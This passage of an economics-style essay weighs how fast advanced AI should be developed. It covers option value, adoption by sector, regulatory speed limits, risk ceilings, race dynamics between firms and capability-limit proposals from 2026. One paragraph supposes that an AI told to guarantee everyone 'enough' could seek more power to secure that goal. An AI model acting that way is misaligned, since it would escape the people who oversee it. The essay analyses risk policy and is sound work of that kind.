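|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at utility 80 | 18 | 80 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Man at utility 10 | 88 | 10 | Refuse | Build |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives weight to lost benefits, while Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst case. For AI, minimax regret has the advantage of responding to how close people are to the ceiling. Under maximin, a man who has almost nothing must protect it, however large the benefits he gives up. But minimax regret is a crude guide, since it implies that the man should build the AI even if it is almost certain to kill him.

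### Aiming for enough

O'Neill and his co-authors are post-growth economists, who hold that once people have met their needs, more income does not significantly improve their wellbeing. They conclude from this saturation that rich countries should stop pursuing growth for its own sake. They also think that developing AI in an economy devoted to endless growth makes a catastrophe more likely.

O'Neill and colleagues instead propose satisficing, which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any single goal to an extreme. They define "enough" using the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a diagram with two rings. The inner ring marks the least that people need in areas such as health, education and energy, and the outer ring marks how much pressure the environment can bear. They think AI should help to bring everyone into the space between the rings. They would also limit the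 energy or computing power that AI uses, take its development away from profit-seeking companies, and favour tools that people direct over agents that act on their own.

One rule of caution holds that further gains from AI stop justifying more danger only once everyone has enough. This rule handles poverty better than maximin does, because until that point the benefits still count for a great deal and people may accept some risk to get them.

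However, the premise about income is stronger than the evidence supports. At a γ of 1.24, the figure used by the US Environmental Protection Agency, doubling the average American's consumption would still raise her utility by about a tenth. It is also unclear how many years of life are enough. There is little reason to spend resources on a cure for ageing if 80 healthy years are enough, but if they aren't, even the richest people are far from having enough. O'Neill and his co-authors would let communities decide such limits democratically, which leaves open what to do when an old population and a young one disagree.

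They also recommend satisficing for AI systems themselves. They find it harder to imagine a disaster from an AI that tries to bring everyone into the Doughnut than from one that maximises economic output. Perhaps so, but a system told to guarantee that everyone always has enough could still seek more power, because more power would make the guarantee more secure.

Their preference for tools is more promising. They cite the success of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. If such tools could deliver most of the medical benefits, people would lose little by giving up more autonomous systems, and Rawls's condition about gains would come much closer to being met. But O'Neill and his co-authors go too far when they say that relying on tools would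 remove the existential risks, because a tool that explains how viruses work could also help someone build one.

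## What the asymmetry implies for the pace of AI development

Building advanced AI slowly has a particular advantage if the worst mistake is permanent, because developers who wait can still launch an AI later but can't undo the launch of a deadly one. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

### What waiting to learn is worth

The woman at utility 80 had an expected utility of 88.2 from launching an AI that would either raise her to 98 or, with a 10 percent chance, kill everyone. If society can instead decide in a second period, after research has shown whether the AI is deadly, her expected utility is 96.2 before subtracting any loss from the delay. The option value is the difference, 8 units, so she should accept any delay that lowers her expected utility by less than that.

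| Chance that the AI is deadly | Launch now | Never launch | Wait, then decide | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 97.0 | 80 | 97.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 percent | 88.2 | 80 | 96.2 | 8.0 |
| 18.4 percent | 80.0 | 80 | 94.7 | 14.7 |
| 40 percent | 58.8 | 80 | 90.8 | 10.8 |
| 90 percent | 9.8 | 80 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The research is worth most when the choice would be hardest without it. If she is nearly sure that the AI is safe, or nearly sure that it is deadly, learning the truth rarely changes what she does. The research is also worth less if it is unreliable. At a 10 percent risk, research that misses half of all deadly AIs has an option value of 4.

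These figures depend on the harm being irreversible. If society could switch off a harmful AI after losing only 5 units of utility, launching now would be worth 95.7 units, and waiting would be better only if it reduced utility by less than half a unit.

Deaths during the delay count against waiting. Suppose the woman might die during the research from a disease that a safe AI would have cured. If her chance of dying is d, waiting is worth (1 − d) × 96.2, and she should prefer to launch now if d is above 8.3 percent. About 0.8 percent of the world's people die each year. If AI could prevent all those deaths, the average person should be willing to wait up to about 11 years for a definite answer. A patient with a 20 percent chance of dying during the delay should prefer to launch now.

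The larger the benefits of AI, the more the case for delay depends on research that can make a deadly AI safe, not just detect the danger. In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, a safe AI would extend a person's life from 40 years to 1,400. If the AI has a 10 percent chance of being deadly, launching it now gives her 1,260 expected years. Research that only detects a deadly AI would save the 40 years she already has. That adds 4 expected years, which a 0.3 percent chance of dying during the delay is enough to cancel. Research that could also repair a deadly AI would add 140 expected years, so she should accept up to a 10 percent chance of dying while she waits. When the gain is only from 80 to 98 units, detection is worth 8 units and repair 9.8, so the distinction hardly matters.

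How long to wait also depends on whose losses count, even for people who agree on every fact about AI. In Bostrom's example of a 50 percent AI risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years for someone who counts only people now alive. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, and thinks other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending it each year, should wait about 38 years, until the AI risk has fallen to 0.9 percent.

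### Gradual adoption

Society can also adopt a technology in some sectors before others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back, and from then on they suffer damage in proportion to its productivity. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so the sectors where the damage would be smallest should switch first and the most dangerous ones last.

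In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that adopt the technology cannot later abandon it, and the damage is one to five times what a sector produces. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The table uses their formula to show how many sectors should have switched if no disaster has happened.

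| Years since the technology appeared | New technology improves by 2.6 percent a year | New technology improves by 3.8 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 | 29 percent | 14 percent |
| 40 | 78 percent | 30 percent |
| 50 | 100 percent | 58 percent |
| 60 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

After the first two decades or so, the better technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that permanent damage grows with the technology's productivity. At a discount rate of 4 percent, damage that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount, and damage that grows by 3.8 percent has a present value of 500 times that amount. The other reason is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share of them.

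Benefits have no ceiling in this model, because people value every extra unit of output equally. The case for caution depends on both irreversibility and damage that grows with productivity. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit the result to damages that are "large and proportional" to productivity. If AI's harms stayed the same size as its benefits grew, faster improvement would be a reason to adopt it sooner.

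The model also requires growth below the discount rate, so it can't be used for an economy that grows by 30 percent a year. The disaster in the model destroys economic output but doesn't wipe out humanity.

Firms left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they ignore some of the damage to other people. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm bears only the square root of the damage it causes, such as 2 units out of 4. By their formula, 92 percent of sectors would then use the slower-growing new technology after 30 years, instead of 29 percent. They suggest taxing the technology's use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

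Their least convincing assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Society may not discover what a superintelligence does until somebody builds one. If people can learn only by using the technology, waiting is pointless, but a limited trial may be worthwhile. Suppose a trial would reveal whether the AI in the woman's gamble is deadly, but a deadly AI would have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone during the trial. The trial would be worth 95.4 to her, almost as much as learning without risk. If the trial were as dangerous as a full launch, it would have no option value.

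The economist Joshua Gans finds that when a technology's harms are uncertain, making companies liable afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. A court can see the harm that occurred, while a regulator has to guess. But Gans also found, in the first version of his paper, that the best approach depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. Liability is better suited to bounded harms, because after an extinction nobody would be left to sue or pay damages.

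### A speed limit that follows the evidence

A regulator usually knows less about a technology than the company developing it, and the company may care less than the regulator does about harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) asks what the regulator should do if it doesn't know what the company has learned or how reckless it is. In the paper's model, people learn by expanding the technology and by letting time pass, and an expansion can't be reversed.

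Their answer is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would itself expand the technology, given the public evidence, and forbids the company from going further. The limit rises when the evidence is good and stays the same when it is bad. The company can go more slowly without penalty.

Suppose the public evidence justifies doubling a system's users this year, and a regulator sets that as the limit. A company whose private tests have gone badly may choose to expand less, which benefits society. If the tests have gone well, the company still has to wait before expanding further, so society loses some benefits, but the regulator could not have told it apart from a reckless company making the same request. A tax would be less reliable than a limit, because a company that expected large enough profits would pay it and expand anyway.

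Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better guaranteed result than the speed limit across everything the company might know or want. Among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon later, provided the number of possible technology levels is finite. The proof still holds if time lets people reduce the danger as well as learn about it.

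The worst case here concerns only the company, so the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is harmful and a judgement about how bad the harm would be. A regulator who expected AI's benefits to level off would set a lower limit than one who didn't, and the theorem applies to both. The speed limit therefore still depends on the argument about bounded benefits and harms, which maximin and the other precautionary rules avoid.

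### Limiting both risk and delay

A government might want both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline that keeps safety measures from delaying AI for too long. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines when an AI lab can meet both. Gan starts from the same 18-month rush from automated programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with its 75 percent chance of losing control.

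At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the hazard rises to 1.2 a month. At that rate, the probability of a catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent.

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies combined, or about 0.016 each. No stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival country overtake the leading one.

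Without any safety research, the danger from just running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. A lab that does only safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months, so this would take it about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of delay. But the lab also needs computing power to develop its models, and if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

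In Gan's main solution, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows the original schedule a year late. By then it has four times as many chips, so keeping to the schedule takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. This meets both limits as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent.

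The drawback is that customers get no AI services for two and a half years. Over five years, they lose 13 percent of the value of those services. The table compares this policy with two under which customers lose less.

| Policy | Productivity needed to meet both limits (assumed level = 1) | Risk of catastrophe at the assumed level | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2 percent | 13 percent |
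| One year of safety research, then the usual 5 percent to safety | 1.08 | 9 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40 percent to safety | 1.00 | 8 percent | 4.1 percent |

These results would justify slowing down even if the benefits of AI had no ceiling. Cutting the risk from 75 to 8 percent raises the chance of success from 25 to 92 percent, which is worth doing even if the delay destroys up to 73 percent of the value of success. The case for slowing down is weaker if AI is less dangerous. If the risk at full speed were 5 percent, reducing the hazard by the same proportion would be worth losing only about 5 percent of the value of success.

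The most important inputs are judgements rather than measurements. The 12-month deadline, the 18 months and the 75 percent all come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which presents its figures as an example. In the same post, the project guesses that good regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats that regulation as a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to reduce the risk that much. The figure of 2.9 months per halving depends on this productivity and on an assumption about how much faster research goes with more computing power.

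Gan also assumes that safety research on early models protects later ones equally well. If half of that research became useless as models improved, even the most cautious policy in the table would require safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. But if the risk at full speed were 25 percent and the ceiling stayed the same, researchers would need to halve the risk only 3.6 times, which would take 10.5 months.

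A monthly ceiling also protects less than it seems to. A lab that stayed at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than a lab at full speed. The table shows a much lower risk because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period. Limiting the total risk would be a more direct control.

### How competition changes the pace

A company racing its rivals may refuse a delay that would benefit everyone. Suppose the first firm to build artificial general intelligence wins a prize of 100, but there is a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe instead, in which every firm loses 100. With two equally matched firms, each expects 0.7 × 50 − 30, or 5. With three, each expects −6.7, so all would be better off if nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while the others continue expects −30, so each firm stays in the race.

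The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues has a critical market size for this reason. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, told UChicago Harris (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Adding firms also makes a catastrophe more likely, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but its effect on the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With only a few firms, extra resources can make development safer, so a cap on computing power could increase the risk.

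Firms may sometimes slow down without being forced to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that risk a shared disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, both hold back, since a disaster would end their profits. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because one can build a lead before its rival reacts.

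The risk may have to be very high before firms gain from restraint. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, while keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 5 percent. The firms gain from slowing down only if the risk is above 15 percent a year, assuming it is constant once they get ahead of safety research. In Jones's model, by contrast, society should not use an AI that produces 10 percent growth if the risk is above about 1.7 percent a year. Firms count their own lost profits, which are bounded, but not the lives other people would lose.

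Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could achieve. In the model, three competing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If one rule bound them all, they would maximise their joint payoff by taking 69 months, and the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. Only the slower pace is a result of the model, because Gan set the strength of competition to produce the 18 months. If just one lab adopted the slower rule, its rivals would also slow down, but by less. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, would reduce the risk only to 53.6 percent.

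Another approach is to make each firm pay for the danger it creates. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, calculates how much liability a firm would need to face before waiting became worthwhile again. Since nobody could collect damages after an extinction, a government would have to charge for the risk in advance, perhaps through compulsory insurance or a fee. To set the charge, it would need to estimate the risk, as it would to enforce a ceiling.

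### The proposals of 2026

Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh report that other AI leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster.

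In the long term, the AI Futures Project would prefer to cap each company's risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Independent assessors with access to the companies would estimate the risk. Three companies at the cap would together reach a 40 percent risk in about 17 months and 59 percent in 30. For comparison, the AI Futures Project notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

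This cap is acceptable only if extinction is a finite loss. Even then, the benefits of AI alone would hardly justify it. In Jones's model, infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 33 percent at a curvature of 1.24, and 7.1 percent at a curvature of 2. The AI Futures Project defends the cap by arguing that stopping isn't safe either. It suggests setting the cap at the lowest risk the United States could achieve alone if other countries did not regulate AI properly, and it thinks China would catch up about a year after an American halt. If China would also stop, that defence fails and the cap should be much lower.

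The project also proposes simpler rules, such as making companies devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to published safety research. Gan shows that these fixed shares and a risk ceiling fail in different ways. If safety research is half as productive as expected, a risk ceiling delays development by 25 months instead of 12, while fixed shares keep the delay at 12 months but let the risk rise. If safety research achieves nothing, fixed shares make a catastrophe 5.4 percentage points more likely than it would be if development went at full speed. Someone who thinks the harm far outweighs the benefits should therefore prefer the ceiling, though someone more worried about deaths during a delay, or about losing to a rival, has a reason to prefer fixed shares.

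On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

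That position assumes that losing control would be worse than giving up everything superintelligence could add. This assumption is easiest to defend if AI below the limit already provides most of the benefits. If that AI brings people to a utility of 95 out of a possible 100, going further adds 5 and risks 95, so the highest acceptable chance of disaster is 5 percent. If it brings them only to 50, the highest acceptable chance is 50 percent, and a permanent limit is much harder to justify. A temporary limit can be justified even if the benefits are unlimited, as long as they will still be available after the safeguards are ready and the losses during the wait are smaller than the reduction in risk.

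Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies define such limits by comparing their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes the idea as coming at a nervous moment for the industry, just after AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), companies would not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. The essay by Altman and Brockman names no outside body to check this.

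In his reply on 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. He also warned that if companies limited only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The Rupture Brief gives an example from his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capabilities index because of what happened later in training. Kaplan suggested placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

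His objection assumes only that the possible harm depends on what a model can do, regardless of how its developers trained it, so it applies whether or not AI's benefits have a ceiling. If that assumption is right, a limit on perplexity could delay the benefits without reducing the danger, and might even increase the danger. Such a mistake would matter more the larger the possible loss is.

Preparing to slow AI development has far smaller downsides than slowing it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build up their ability to regulate AI now in case they need it later. The AI Futures Project similarly recommends testing the rules early, starting with a requirement to devote 5 to 20 percent of computing power to safety. Its members disagree about whether aggressive slowing should begin today, but they all support these trials. Even someone who expects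 enormous benefits and a small risk could agree, because the trials would delay AI very little, and a government that skipped them might be unable to slow development when the evidence justified it.
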